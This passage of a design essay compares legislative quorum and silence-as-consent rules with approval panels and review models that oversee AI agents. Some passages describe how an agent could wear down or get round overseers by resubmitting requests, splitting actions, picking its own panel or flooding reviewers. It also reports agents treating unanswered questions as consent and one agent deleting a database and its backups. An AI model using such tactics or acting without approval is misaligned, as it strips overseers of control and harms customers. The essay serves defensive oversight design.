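Arresting absent members has worked when officers could reach them. In 1787, 19 members of Pennsylvania's assembly stayed away to block a vote on calling a convention to ratify the US Constitution. A mob helped officers drag two of them back, which was enough for a quorum. In 1870, Texas officers arrested 13 senators who had walked out, and the Senate then passed the bill they opposed. During another Texas walkout in 1876, the House journal listed some members as "present under arrest".

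Legislators who walk out today usually leave the state. The Texas House issued civil warrants the day after its Democrats left in 2025, but its officers had no power to seize them in Illinois or New York. In Michigan, members who stayed behind used a formal procedure for retrieving absentees, but according to CSG Midwest's *A regionwide review of the requirements for a legislative quorum* (2025), it brought no one back.

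#### Fines

Colonial Virginia fined absent members as much as a thousand pounds of tobacco. In 2023, the Texas House adopted a fine of $500 a day for members who break a quorum, and banned them from using campaign funds to pay. The Texas Tribune's *Denying quorum has been a Texas political strategy since 1870* explains that members can easily get round this if a wealthy supporter hires them as consultants. A committee fined the 2025 absentees eight months after they had returned. The fines were $8,000 each, nearly $422,000 in all, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas Supreme Court rejects Greg Abbott request to oust Democrats*.

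The 2025 walkout was less than half as long as the July 2021 walkout, which took place before the fine existed. This is weak evidence that the fine worked, because the Democrats had linked their return to the end of the session and to events in California. Oregon's senators began fining absentees $325 a day on June 1, 2023, only two weeks before the deal, so the effect of that fine is also hard to judge.

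#### Removal from office

Texas's governor and attorney general sought a harsher penalty. They asked the Texas Supreme Court to remove some of the 2025 absentees from office, arguing that members who flee abandon their seats. The court refused in May 2026. The chief justice wrote that the House had regained its quorum in two weeks through ordinary politics, without help from judges. He left open whether a court might act if political remedies failed in future.

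Phillips argued against removal because the Texas constitution leaves discipline to each house. A house can expel a member by a two-thirds vote, but it can't expel them again for the same offence if voters re-elect them. Overseers aren't elected, so a company can replace one much more easily than a legislature can remove a member.

In 2022, Oregon voters approved a rule that automatically bars a legislator with ten unexcused absences from serving the next term. Ten senators reached that number during the 2023 walkout. They argued that the wording let them serve one more term first, but in February 2024 the state's supreme court ruled that they couldn't run that year. Ballotpedia lists five Oregon walkouts from 2019 to 2023 and none from then until August 2025.

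The rule may therefore deter members now that they know what it means. It failed to prevent the longest walkout in Oregon's history, perhaps partly because of its design. After the tenth absence, a senator faced no further penalty under the rule for staying away another month.

#### Redefining the quorum

A majority can also try to change what counts as a quorum. Republicans in the Minnesota House argued that it had only 133 members while one seat was vacant, so their 67 were a majority. When the presiding officer disagreed and adjourned the meeting, they overruled him and elected a speaker. The state's supreme court held that the quorum was 68, because vacant seats count toward the chamber's total of 134.

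Congress uses the opposite rule. Mahler (2025) explains in *The (Quorum) Call is Coming from Inside the House* that Congress now requires a majority of the members "chosen, sworn, and living" for a quorum, so that it could still function after an attack that killed many of them. If only 135 of 435 representatives survived, the House would need 68 members instead of 218, which it could not assemble. Mahler thinks this interpretation is hard to reconcile with the weight that the Supreme Court gives to the practice of the First Congress.

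Counting every seat stops a faction from using a temporary vacancy to take control, while counting only living members keeps the institution working after a disaster. The Minnesota case also shows that a company should choose a definition before a dispute arises, because someone who wants a request approved has a reason to argue that a missing overseer was never on the panel.

In *Changing The Rules of the Game*, Cox expects majorities to lower a high quorum unless they have a reason not to or the procedure prevents them. The states that still require a two-thirds quorum set it in their constitutions, so a majority can't just vote to lower it when the minority walks out.

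#### Trying again

Calling another session has the best record of any response to a walkout, at least in Texas. It defeated the walkouts of 2003 and 2021, and in 2025 the governor called a second session on the day the first one ended. Repeated sessions favor the majority because the absentees have to keep living away from home, while the majority only has to show up for work.

In 2011, Republicans held 19 of the 33 seats in Wisconsin's senate, but the state constitution required three-fifths of the members, or 20, to be present for a vote on certain financial bills. All 14 Democrats left for Illinois to stop a bill that cut public employees' bargaining rights. After three weeks, the Republicans removed the financial parts, which lowered the quorum to an ordinary majority, and passed the rest while the Democrats were still away.

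An AI agent could use either method on an approval panel. It never gets tired, so it could submit the same request every hour until an opponent was asleep. It could also split a risky action into parts that each need fewer approvals. A company can guard against this by linking related requests, carrying old objections over to new versions and requiring the agent to show what has changed.

### The Senate's cloture rule

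In the US Senate, by contrast, a minority can block a bill without leaving. Senators have long been able to prevent a vote by continuing to debate, or these days by threatening to. The Senate can end debate by a vote called cloture. Since creating the procedure in 1917, it has changed both the fraction required and which senators it counts.

The numbers below assume a Senate of 100, although it had 96 members until 1959.

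| Rule from | Support needed to end debate | If all 100 vote | If 80 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | two-thirds of those voting | 67 | 54 |
| 1949 | two-thirds of all senators | 67 | 67 |
| 1959 | two-thirds of those voting | 67 | 54 |
| 1975 | three-fifths of all senators | 60 | 60 |

The Senate adopted the 1949 version as part of a compromise. It allowed cloture on more kinds of business, including motions to take up a bill, but opponents' absences no longer helped the side seeking cloture. Ten years later, the Senate went back to counting only those who voted.

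The 1975 change made cloture easier when nearly every senator votes, which is the effect people usually describe, but harder when 88 or fewer vote. With 88 voting, the old two-thirds rule would require only 59 votes, and the current rule requires 60.

The change also shifted the burden of attendance from opponents to supporters. When the rule counts only those voting, supporters need two votes for each opponent. If 66 senators want to end debate and 34 don't, the motion fails, but it passes if one opponent goes home. Opponents therefore have to stay near the chamber. Under the 1975 rule, supporters need 60 of their own side in the chamber however few opponents turn up, so 41 opponents can all leave and the motion will still fail. If the majority keeps the Senate in session overnight to wear opponents out, one opponent can stay to demand a quorum, and the majority has to produce 51 senators.

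Dorf (2011), in *Super-majority Quorum Requirements*, notes that a supermajority quorum may have no effect in a body like the Senate. If ending debate takes 60 votes, at least 60 senators must already be present to end it. Likewise, a company that requires five approvals from nine overseers doesn't need a separate rule that five must take part.

Norman Ornstein, a political scientist, and Al Franken, a former senator, have proposed reversing the rule, so that debate ends unless 41 senators vote to continue it. This is the same as requiring 60 votes to end debate when all 100 senators vote, but not when some are absent. With the same votes, the motion on John Bolton's nomination, which failed 54 to 38, would have succeeded under the proposal because fewer than 41 senators opposed it. But the proposal might also have led some of the eight senators who didn't vote to turn up, which is what Ornstein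 and Franken want.

The Senate now uses different counting rules for different kinds of votes. Cloture on most bills takes three-fifths of all senators, but cloture on a change to the Senate's own rules still takes two-thirds of those voting. A simple majority of those voting has been enough for cloture on most nominations since 2013 and on Supreme Court nominations since 2017. An approval system could also vary its counting rule by type of action. It might require a fixed number of approvals to delete records, so that supporters have to find the missing overseers. For a routine restart, it might count only the votes cast, and opponents would have to vote no to stop it.

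### Overseers who would rather not say no

A small panel of overseers can lose its quorum without an organised walkout, which is unlikely anyway because overseers rarely belong to opposing parties. Stopping the Texas House took at least 51 absences, but four are enough to stop a panel of nine with a quorum of six. Illness and overwork may account for three of those. The fourth absentee is then in much the same position as Whitsett in Michigan, whose single absence was decisive because so many others were already away.

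Staying silent is also easier for an overseer than walking out is for a legislator. Legislators who walk out leave their families, neglect second jobs, pay for hotels and hold up bills they support. Most walkouts end when those burdens become too heavy. An overseer can ignore one request indefinitely while answering all the others. The poor record of walkouts in Texas therefore gives a company with a participation quorum no reason to think that silence will fail too.

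Legislators who break a quorum usually want everyone to know why, but an overseer who stays silent may want to hide the reason. Vermeule quotes Jeremy Bentham on a deputy who can't honourably vote for a bad measure but is afraid of offending "a protector, a minister, or a friend". By staying away, the deputy fails in his duty without damaging his reputation. A junior engineer who doubts a director's request is in a similar position.

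Penalties would probably make this worse. A member whom the sergeant-at-arms brings back to the Texas House can still vote no, usually with their party's support. But an engineer who faces a reprimand for missing deadlines, and a director's anger for objecting, may find it safest to approve. A company should therefore make it safe to vote no before it punishes silence. It could hide overseers' names from the requester while keeping them in a log for auditors, or let overseers refer a request to someone more senior instead of rejecting it.

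Hiding names has drawbacks. The requester can't easily ask an anonymous critic for details, and on a panel of five, people may guess who objected. The software can partly solve this by passing questions and answers between the requester and the critic.

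## Institutions that count silence as consent

A legislator can block a bill by walking out only if absence counts against it. Many diplomats and regulators use the opposite rule, under which a proposal goes ahead unless somebody objects by a deadline. They use it for decisions as serious as starting a bombing campaign or testing a new drug on people for the first time, so it's hard to dismiss fail-open rules as careless.

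### NATO's silence procedure

NATO makes all its decisions by consensus. It has no formal voting procedure, as Michel (2024) explains in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, so it needs another way to find out whether its members agree.

At NATO, officials first discuss a proposal in committees and with national capitals to learn who might object and what compromise they would accept. If national representatives can't give their governments' positions at a meeting, the secretary general or a committee chair circulates a written draft with a deadline. The draft becomes NATO's decision if no member objects in writing by the deadline. An objection "breaks silence", and the draft normally goes back to the committee for more work.

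This is the simpler kind of fail-open rule, in which one objection stops the action. The best argument for it is that if every member had to give an explicit yes, a lost email would block the action just as a veto would. If each of NATO's 32 members answered on time 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 32 would answer on time only 52% of the time. For the 193 members of the United Nations, the figure would be 2%.

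Silence also lets a government permit something it would rather not endorse. In 1999, polls showed that 95% of Greeks opposed NATO's intervention over Kosovo. The Greek government chose to stay silent rather than object, so the air campaign could begin, but Greece took no part in the combat missions. Michel thinks it mattered enormously that Greece could acquiesce without having to vote yes.

Vermeule liked absolute majority rules partly because they let people block a measure without openly opposing it. The silence procedure similarly allows people to let a measure through without openly supporting it. That suits an alliance whose reluctant members can stay out of an operation, but it works less well for an approval panel, because customers can't opt out of a deletion that an overseer was reluctant to approve.

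According to Michel, most of NATO's decision-making happens before a proposal reaches the alliance's main council. Silence at the deadline therefore usually follows a long discussion in which any member could have objected. An overseer who first hears of a request when the response period starts has had no earlier chance to object.

An objection can still hold up a decision. In February 2003, Turkey felt threatened by Iraq and asked NATO to plan how to defend it. France, Germany and Belgium objected. After several days, Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to a committee in which France did not take part, and that committee quickly approved it. An agent that could choose its own panel might get round an objector in the same way.

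NATO doesn't count silence as consent for some decisions. Its treaty requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member, and each existing member must then ratify the accession. Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's membership until early 2024 by not ratifying it. A NATO nuclear mission needs explicit political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister.

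### The General Assembly in 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting, its *Decision 74/544* (2020) authorised its president to circulate draft decisions under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. Members adopted this rule by silence too. The president of the UN General Assembly (2020) sent them the proposal on 24 March, and nobody had objected by noon on 27 March.

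Under the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the president consulted a steering committee, then sent every member the draft, the exact deadline and any available information about the draft's effect on the budget. A member could object by emailing a letter to the president. If nobody objected, the president wrote to confirm that the Assembly had adopted the draft. If a member did object, the president told all the members and could refer the draft to its sponsors for further talks. A revised draft then went through another round of at least 72 hours.

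Approval panels need a new round when an agent changes a request after an objection. The overseers need the full time again, since the change may have made the request worse.

The UN General Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions* (2020) lists 37 resolutions that passed this way between March and August. Of these, 21 passed on 30 June, and nearly all of them concerned financing peacekeeping. Much of the list is similarly routine. The Assembly held secret ballots for contested choices, such as electing its next president and new Security Council members.

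Members sometimes objected. In June, the president of the UN General Assembly (2020) reported in a letter that a draft procedure for voting without a meeting had failed because at least one member objected. Voting on drafts was not technically possible at the time, so one objection could defeat a proposal however many members wanted it.

A rule like this is stricter in a large body than in a small one. If each of 193 members has a 1% chance of objecting to a draft, at least one will object 86% of the time. With nine overseers, that happens 9% of the time. A company that copies the procedure gets much less protection from it than the General Assembly does, even if its overseers are just as attentive.

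### Absence and abstention in the Security Council

The UN Security Council has five permanent members with a veto: China, France, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), the UK and the US. For all but procedural decisions, Article 27(3) of the UN Charter originally required an "affirmative vote of seven members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council had 11 members then, but now has 15 and needs nine yes votes.

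The UN Security Council has let proposals pass when a permanent member abstains, although on a literal reading of Article 27 of the UN Charter they should fail because that member hasn't given a concurring vote. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a survey of early practice, counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 that passed with at least one permanent member abstaining. In 1949 the Council recommended Israel for UN membership by nine votes to one, with a permanent member abstaining. Some elected members protested that the Council couldn't modify the Charter by its own practice, but none of them formally challenged the ruling that the recommendation had passed.

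How to count an absent member was a harder question. From January until 1 August 1950, the Soviet representative boycotted the Security Council because the Nationalist government, which had lost the Chinese civil war, still held China's seat. North Korea invaded South Korea in June, and by 7 July the Council had passed three resolutions on the war without him. A United Nations table of that year's meetings lists the votes as 9–0 on 25 June, 7–1 on 27 June and 7–0 on 7 July.

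The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)* (1950), adopted on 27 June, recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. It records that Yugoslavia voted no, Egypt and India did not participate, and the Soviet Union was absent. The resolution received seven yes votes, the minimum it needed to pass, but a Soviet no vote would have blocked it.

The Soviet Union later argued that the decisions were invalid because two permanent members, itself and the legitimate government of China, had been absent. It also argued that the 27 June resolution had only six valid yes votes, since the Nationalist representative had no right to cast the seventh. Other members replied that an absence was not a negative vote, that the Council in practice treated it like an abstention, and that every permanent member present had agreed.

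The Texas Democrats could stop their legislature by leaving because it required a quorum. The Security Council had no quorum rule, so the Soviet Union gave up its veto by boycotting and gained nothing. An overseer who ignores requests in protest under a fail-open rule makes the same mistake, because their silence counts as approval.

Two decades later, the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The court's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) rejected this argument because Council members had consistently treated voluntary abstention as not blocking a resolution. It added that a permanent member that wants to prevent a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote".

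The opinion concerns abstention by members who took part, not absence. The court could infer a lack of objection because those members knew what was proposed and could easily have stopped it. The Soviet representative had also chosen to stay away. An overseer on an approval panel who never received the request has made no choice, so the court's reasoning doesn't apply.

A permanent member's abstention waives its veto, but no abstention counts toward the nine yes votes a resolution needs, so seven abstentions are enough to defeat a proposal in today's Council. Even if every permanent member abstains, the Council can't act without explicit approval from nine others. A company could copy this arrangement by requiring three approvals from the panel while letting a security lead's silence waive a separate veto.

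### One council, two meanings of abstention

In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states adopt laws, the effect of abstaining depends on the type of vote. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) provides that abstentions don't prevent decisions that require unanimity. This rule covers only members who are present or represented.

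About 80% of EU legislation needs a qualified majority instead. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, that usually means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under this rule, an abstention counts as a vote against.

Suppose 14 states vote yes, 13 abstain and none votes no. The proposal passes if it needs unanimity but fails if it needs a qualified majority, which is supposed to be the easier test. This happens because unanimity gives each state a veto, and a state that abstains declines to use it. A qualified majority requires enough yes votes, and abstentions don't count towards them.

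| Requirement | Abstention | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council: no veto | doesn't block | doesn't block, in the Council's practice |
| Security Council: nine yes votes | same effect as a no | same effect as a no |
| EU Council: unanimity | doesn't block | not covered unless another member represents the absentee |
| EU Council: qualified majority | counts as a no | adds no support |

A state that has opted out of a policy, such as the euro, doesn't count in the total, much like a recused overseer whom a panel leaves out.

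In foreign policy, a state can abstain with a formal declaration that frees it from applying the decision. If the states that do this make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population, the decision fails. A panel of nine could adapt this by ignoring one or two abstentions but escalating a request when three overseers abstain. A single overseer may abstain for lack of expertise, but three abstentions suggest a problem with the request.

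### Drug trials that may begin after 30 days

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company or researcher must usually file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, let the trial begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application. The FDA can allow an earlier start or stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold.

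This is a fail-open rule for an activity that can kill people, but several features make it safer. The FDA tells the applicant in writing when it received the file, so both sides know when the review period began. The FDA can impose a hold on the sole ground that the file lacks the information needed to assess the risks. Other grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to the participants, unqualified investigators and misleading information about the drug.

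Objecting is easy because the FDA can impose a hold by telephone and then has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. The order must come from the director of the division reviewing the drug or someone acting for the director. Some commenters on the rules wanted most holds to wait until the applicant had exhausted every appeal, but the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that the hold procedure is designed for reviewers who have little time to decide. A 30-day deadline for objecting would give no protection if an objection took longer than that to prepare.

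Once the FDA has found a specific problem and placed a hold, its silence no longer counts as consent. The applicant must answer the FDA's concerns, and the agency then has 30 days to reply, but the trial can't resume until the FDA gives permission. According to an FDA staff manual, an incomplete answer doesn't start the 30-day period, and reviewers have 14 days to notify the applicant.

The FDA can also suspend a trial that has already begun. If it proposes to end an IND permanently, the applicant normally has 30 days to respond, and if the applicant stays silent, the agency terminates the IND. If the danger is immediate and substantial, the agency can terminate first and offer a hearing later.

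The text reproduced by CustomsMobile requires written FDA authorisation before emergency research can begin on patients who are unable to consent, for example because they are unconscious. An ordinary trial can go ahead if the FDA stays silent, but participants must still consent and an ethics board must still approve the research.

#### How much silence there really is

The FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs in the 2013 financial year and placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Botanical drugs fare worse, with about a quarter of applications through 2020 initially placed on hold or withdrawn, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*. These figures show that somebody reads the files, so an absence of objections carries some weight, but they don't show how many bad trials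 got through.

In practice, applicants often get an explicit answer. The University of Minnesota's *IND and IDE review process* tells researchers to expect an email and then a letter confirming that the study may proceed. It strongly recommends that anyone who has heard nothing after 30 days check with the FDA reviewer before starting, even though the law permits the trial by default.

The 30-day clock also covers only part of the wait. Applicants can ask the FDA for a meeting before they file, and *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the US health department (HHS), reports an average of 380 days between that request and the filing. Much of the work on an acceptable file happens before the clock starts, just as most of NATO's negotiation happens before a draft goes out.

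In 2026, the FDA launched a pilot programme in which it reviews parts of an application as applicants complete them. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* explains that the 30-day clock will still start only when the last part arrives. The agency is trying to speed up the process without approving an unfinished application by staying silent.

### Permits that officials fail to decide

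The EU's Services Directive of 2006 also counts silence as consent for many business permits. An authority must set a reasonable period for its decision and publish it in advance. The period starts once the applicant has submitted all the documents. The authority can extend it once if the case is complex, provided it explains why before the period ends. If it then fails to answer, the law treats the permit as granted, which lawyers call deemed approval.

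The authority also has to acknowledge the application, state the deadline and, where the rule applies, warn that silence will mean approval. This protects the applicant if an official loses the file, and prevents the official from later claiming not to have known.

Governments may choose a different default when an overriding public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties, justifies it. That exception covers people a permit might harm, whose position is much like that of customers whose records an agent would delete. The directive also excludes some sectors entirely, such as healthcare and financial services.

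There is little direct evidence on whether deemed approval makes decisions faster or lets more bad permits through. Average processing times could mislead, because an authority that is about to miss its deadline can refuse the application or ask for another document. Either response improves the average without helping the applicant. A good study would follow permits after approval, compare those granted by silence with those an official examined, and count the sound applications that officials refused just to meet the deadline.

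Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its review deadlines had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The FDA doesn't approve a drug automatically when a deadline passes, so the study is about hurried decisions rather than silence. But if a company gives its overseers less time to respond, more of them may stay silent and those who do answer may make worse decisions.

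### Could an AI agent's action meet the same conditions?

The regulatory cases that work have a complete file, proof of when the reviewer received it, a fixed deadline, someone responsible for objecting and a way to stop the activity later. Diplomatic bodies rely more on prior negotiation and on members having staff who watch for drafts. An agent's request to delete a production database meets the regulatory conditions less well than a drug trial does.

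| Condition | Drug trial | Database deletion by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete file | missing information justifies a hold | the agent may write the only description |
| Proof of notice | the FDA confirms the date of receipt | a notification may go unread |
| Fixed clock | 30 days | perhaps an hour |
| Accountable reviewer | a named division director's office | five people who may each rely on the others |
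| Power to stop later | the FDA can suspend the trial | the deletion may be over in seconds |

A company can fix some of this. Its software could start the clock only after independently confirming which database the agent means, who uses it and whether a tested backup exists. It could also wait for a named overseer to acknowledge the request, and pass it to a deputy if nobody does.

Acknowledgement makes silence more informative, but only if the overseer then reads the request. In the five-overseer model, an overseer who judges a request objects to 80% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and the overseer reads them all, a lack of objection lowers the chance of harm to about 1 in 470. If the overseer reads only 30%, it lowers the chance to about 1 in 130, not far below the original 1 in 100.

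The volume of requests is therefore a serious problem. The FDA's 1,410 initial applications in a year come to fewer than six per working day, and an agency of specialists reviews them. A busy agent could send one overseer that many requests in a morning. A fail-open clock would need to pause whenever an overseer's queue grew too long, or an agent could get almost anything approved by asking often enough. This is a practical risk because some approval software can already approve requests on a timeout.

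Even when overseers receive perfect notice, a late objection may not prevent harm. A clinical trial exposes people gradually. If it would enrol one patient a week for 50 weeks and doctors spot a dangerous reaction in week three, a hold can protect the other 47. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, so an overseer who objected a minute later could not have protected any of that data.

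A fast, irreversible action can't meet that condition, but a company can sometimes change the action so that it does. The agent could ask to hide the database from users and keep it intact for 30 days instead of erasing it. If nobody objected to the request, the software could hide the database, and any overseer could restore it during that time. Erasing it would still need explicit approvals, because silence during those 30 days might only mean that nobody had needed the records yet.

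The same approach works for a payment that the bank can hold before sending, or a message that sits in an outbox for an hour. It doesn't work for publishing a customer's medical records, because the disclosure can't be undone once strangers have read them. An agent should have to wait for explicit approval before doing that.

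## Approval systems in use for cloud services and AI agents

Some companies already run software that holds an action until enough people approve it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, offers a close match to M-of-N approval. The makers of AI coding agents instead now let a second AI model approve many of the actions that users previously approved.

### Multi-party approval at AWS

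AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes a service that makes certain sensitive operations wait for a team's approval. AWS sets the short list of operations, so a company can't add others, such as deleting its production database. The list covers access to a specially protected kind of backup store, the import of certificates that determine which keys a payment system trusts, and requests to turn this protection on or off. The requirement applies to anyone who requests a listed operation, so an AI agent with valid credentials has to wait just as an engineer would.

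In AWS's Multi-party approval, a team needs at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two approvals, according to *Create an approval team*. For each request, approvers get an email with a link to a web portal that shows who is asking, what they want to do and any comments from them. Approvers can approve or reject, but they can't abstain. *How Multi-party approval works* states that a missing response counts as a rejection.

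AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that requests expire after 24 hours, so the database case from the opening would end in a refusal the next day.

The operation runs automatically as soon as the last approval it needs arrives, so not every approver gets the full 24 hours. Suppose a team of five needs three approvals. Four members would approve a request, and the fifth has spotted a problem and would reject it. If they answer in random order, the operation has a 40% chance of running before the objection arrives. AWS doesn't email approvers about the result, so the fifth member might learn what happened only by checking the portal.

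As with any fixed approval threshold, a timely objection has little more formal effect than silence. It helps mainly if a colleague sees it and looks at the request again.

A company that builds its own panel could add a wait after the last approval, perhaps an hour for an irreversible action, and let any objection during that time send the request back for discussion. The wait would delay every good action too, so it suits deletions better than emergency repairs.

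AWS checks the requester's permissions when the request arrives and again when the team approves it, so the operation doesn't run if somebody has revoked an agent's access in the meantime.

### A team that can't approve its own repair

If three members of that five-person team leave the company and nobody replaces them, the two who remain can't meet the threshold of three, so the team can no longer approve anything. That includes new members, because AWS requires the team to approve any change to its own membership or threshold.

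That requirement stops an administrator, or an agent that has taken over the administrator's account, from replacing every likely objector. But it also means the departed members' silence counts against the repair.

According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the way to resolve this is for the company to open a support ticket with details of a failed approval session, a statement of the business impact and an updated list of approvers. AWS then reviews the case and may refuse the request. People outside the company therefore make the final decision, and they have to work out whether the person asking is a customer who is stuck or an impostor.

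#### Spare members

AWS recommends setting the threshold below the number of approvers, so that the team can still approve requests after losing a member. The table shows how much this helps if each member independently has a 20% chance of dropping out within a year and nobody replaces those who leave.

| Threshold and team size | Spare members | Chance of being unable to approve anything after a year |
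|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 49% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 6% |
| 3 of 7 | 4 | 0.5% |

The risk depends on the size of the team as well as the number of spares. A team of five with one spare is in more danger than a team of three with one spare, because it has more people who might leave.

Spare approvers don't help if every approver becomes unavailable at once. Approvers sign in through a separate AWS identity service, and if someone deletes the company's instance of that service, none of them can reach the portal. A reorganisation could also remove three approvers in a week.

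#### Test sessions

In March 2026, AWS gave administrators a way to check that approvers still respond. The administrator starts a harmless test session, which the approvers have to accept through the portal. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running this test every 90 days. On the assumptions in the table, a company that replaced every missing member after each test would cut a three-of-five team's yearly risk from about 6% to about 0.6%.

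AWS's *Baseline an approval team* lists reasons why approval teams decay: people leave, administrators pick the wrong approvers or set an unsuitable threshold, and approvers gradually lose interest. A test session finds people who have left or stopped answering, but not those who approve every request without reading it.

Replacing a missing member can also fail because of silence. According to AWS's *Update an approval team* (2025), the team first has 24 hours to approve the change, and then each newly invited approver has 24 hours to accept. If any invitee declines or lets the invitation expire, the whole update fails. An administrator who invites several replacements at once can reduce this risk by warning them to expect the email.

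#### When the guarded action is a rescue

The backup stores that AWS protects this way are for emergencies, such as an attack that destroys or encrypts a company's main data. To restore that data, someone must request access to the store, and the approval team must agree. If too few approvers answer, the company stays offline even though its backups are intact.

AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends managing the approval team from a separate recovery organisation, whose accounts don't depend on the ones under attack. That makes it harder for intruders to lock the approvers out, but it doesn't make the approvers respond any faster. AWS warns that multi-party approval may be a poor choice for operations that must run immediately. A company that uses it for recovery needs approvers who are on call, probably in more than one time zone.

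### Microsoft's 24-hour limit

Microsoft also gives approvers 24 hours when someone asks for a temporary administrator role in its identity system, Entra. If nobody approves the request in time, it is blocked, as at AWS, and the person has to submit a new one. Companies can't change the time limit.

The two systems treat a panel differently when only some approvers answer, though. At Microsoft, the first approver to answer decides the request, whether the answer is yes or no. Listing more approvers therefore makes an answer more likely. If each of five approvers has an 80% chance of answering in time, independently of the others, only about one request in 3,000 expires unanswered. But a single hasty approver can grant a request, because no second approval is needed.

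Microsoft's approvals give the requester a role for a set period, during which they can do anything the role allows. A panel that wants to judge each deletion separately needs a narrower kind of approval. Approvers can't approve their own requests, and service principals, the accounts that software uses, can't approve any requests.

### When a coding agent gets no verdict

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can send risky actions to a reviewing model instead of asking the user. The missing overseer is therefore often a program that has crashed or timed out.

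Claude Code denies an action when its review produces no usable verdict. According to Anthropic, when its servers do the reviewing, the response can end before the verdict arrives, the verdict can be unreadable, or the check can time out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn.

Claude Code handles real refusals differently. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. When Claude Code is running without a user, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with its other work.

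Claude Code has a looser rule for reports between agents. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the reviewing model checks the second agent's report before the first agent reads it. If the reviewing model is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a warning that the first agent should verify the work. This fail-open rule seems reasonable because reading an unreviewed report does no damage by itself, and the reviewing model will still check any risky action that follows from it.

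#### Keeping a timeout apart from a refusal

Codex also denies an action when its reviewer times out, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026). When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons and tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

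This largely answers Joshi's objection that denying a request on timeout attributes a refusal to someone who said nothing. The action still doesn't run, but nobody misrepresents the reviewer. The distinction also helps the agent decide whether to retry. Retrying makes sense if the reviewer was overloaded, but repeatedly retrying after a refusal is an attempt to wear the reviewer down.

Codex limits that kind of persistence by interrupting the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action, but only that exact action and only for one attempt. The reviewer then reviews the action again, knowing that the user has approved it, and may still refuse.

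#### Questions that answered themselves

Agents also ask questions that aren't formally requests for permission, such as whether to use the test database or the live one, and failing to answer these can do as much harm as failing to answer a request.

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that waited 60 seconds for an answer and then told the agent to proceed on its best judgement. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, a critical opinion piece, reports that the countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds and that the release notes didn't mention it. Anthropic turned the timer off by default about two days after a user complained, but kept it as an option.

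The timer never applied to permission prompts. For users who had switched those prompts off, though, the question might have been the only remaining check. A company that makes its permission requests fail-closed should therefore also find out what happens when its agents' questions go unanswered.

A user of Cursor, another coding tool, described a similar fault in the bug report *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. When a question timed out, the agent received the same text as when a user deliberately skipped it. The delay before this text arrived ranged from about 44 seconds to about three hours. Agents took the text as consent and went ahead, in some cases while the question was still on the screen.

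### Escalating, holding or terminating a request

None of these products counts an abstention separately from silence. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system that does. Several evaluators, most of them automated, examine the same structured record of an agent's proposed action and why it should be allowed. Each can approve, reject or abstain.

The rule has one threshold for approvals and another for rejections. The system rejects a request if rejections reach their threshold or if any evaluator with a veto rejects it. Otherwise, it approves the request if approvals reach their threshold and escalates it, typically to a human, if they don't.

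With both thresholds set at three, the database case would be escalated because it has only two approvals and no rejections. Silence and abstention would count neither for nor against the deletion. In the five-overseer model, this rule would escalate about 940 of every 10,000 requests, and only about 22 of those would be harmful, so whoever receives the escalations would need a lot of time and patience.

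The prototype by He and Yu has seven evaluators in five classes, including one class that checks written policies and another that simulates the action's effects. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk one needs four from at least three. Requiring several classes guards against approval by evaluators that all check the same thing. It also makes some absences more serious than others, since four approvals from only two classes aren't enough for a high-risk change.

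Approval for a destructive action in this system typically gives five minutes of access. The system checks again just before the action runs, for example to confirm that a server it is about to shut down no longer has traffic.

#### What happens if nobody answers the escalation?

Escalation needs its own default outcome, because the next person may not respond either. Under AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies building agents, the software can respond to a missed approval deadline by notifying other reviewers, escalating to management or falling back to a safe action, typically blocking the operation. AWS warns against having no deadline, because the agent may then stall indefinitely.

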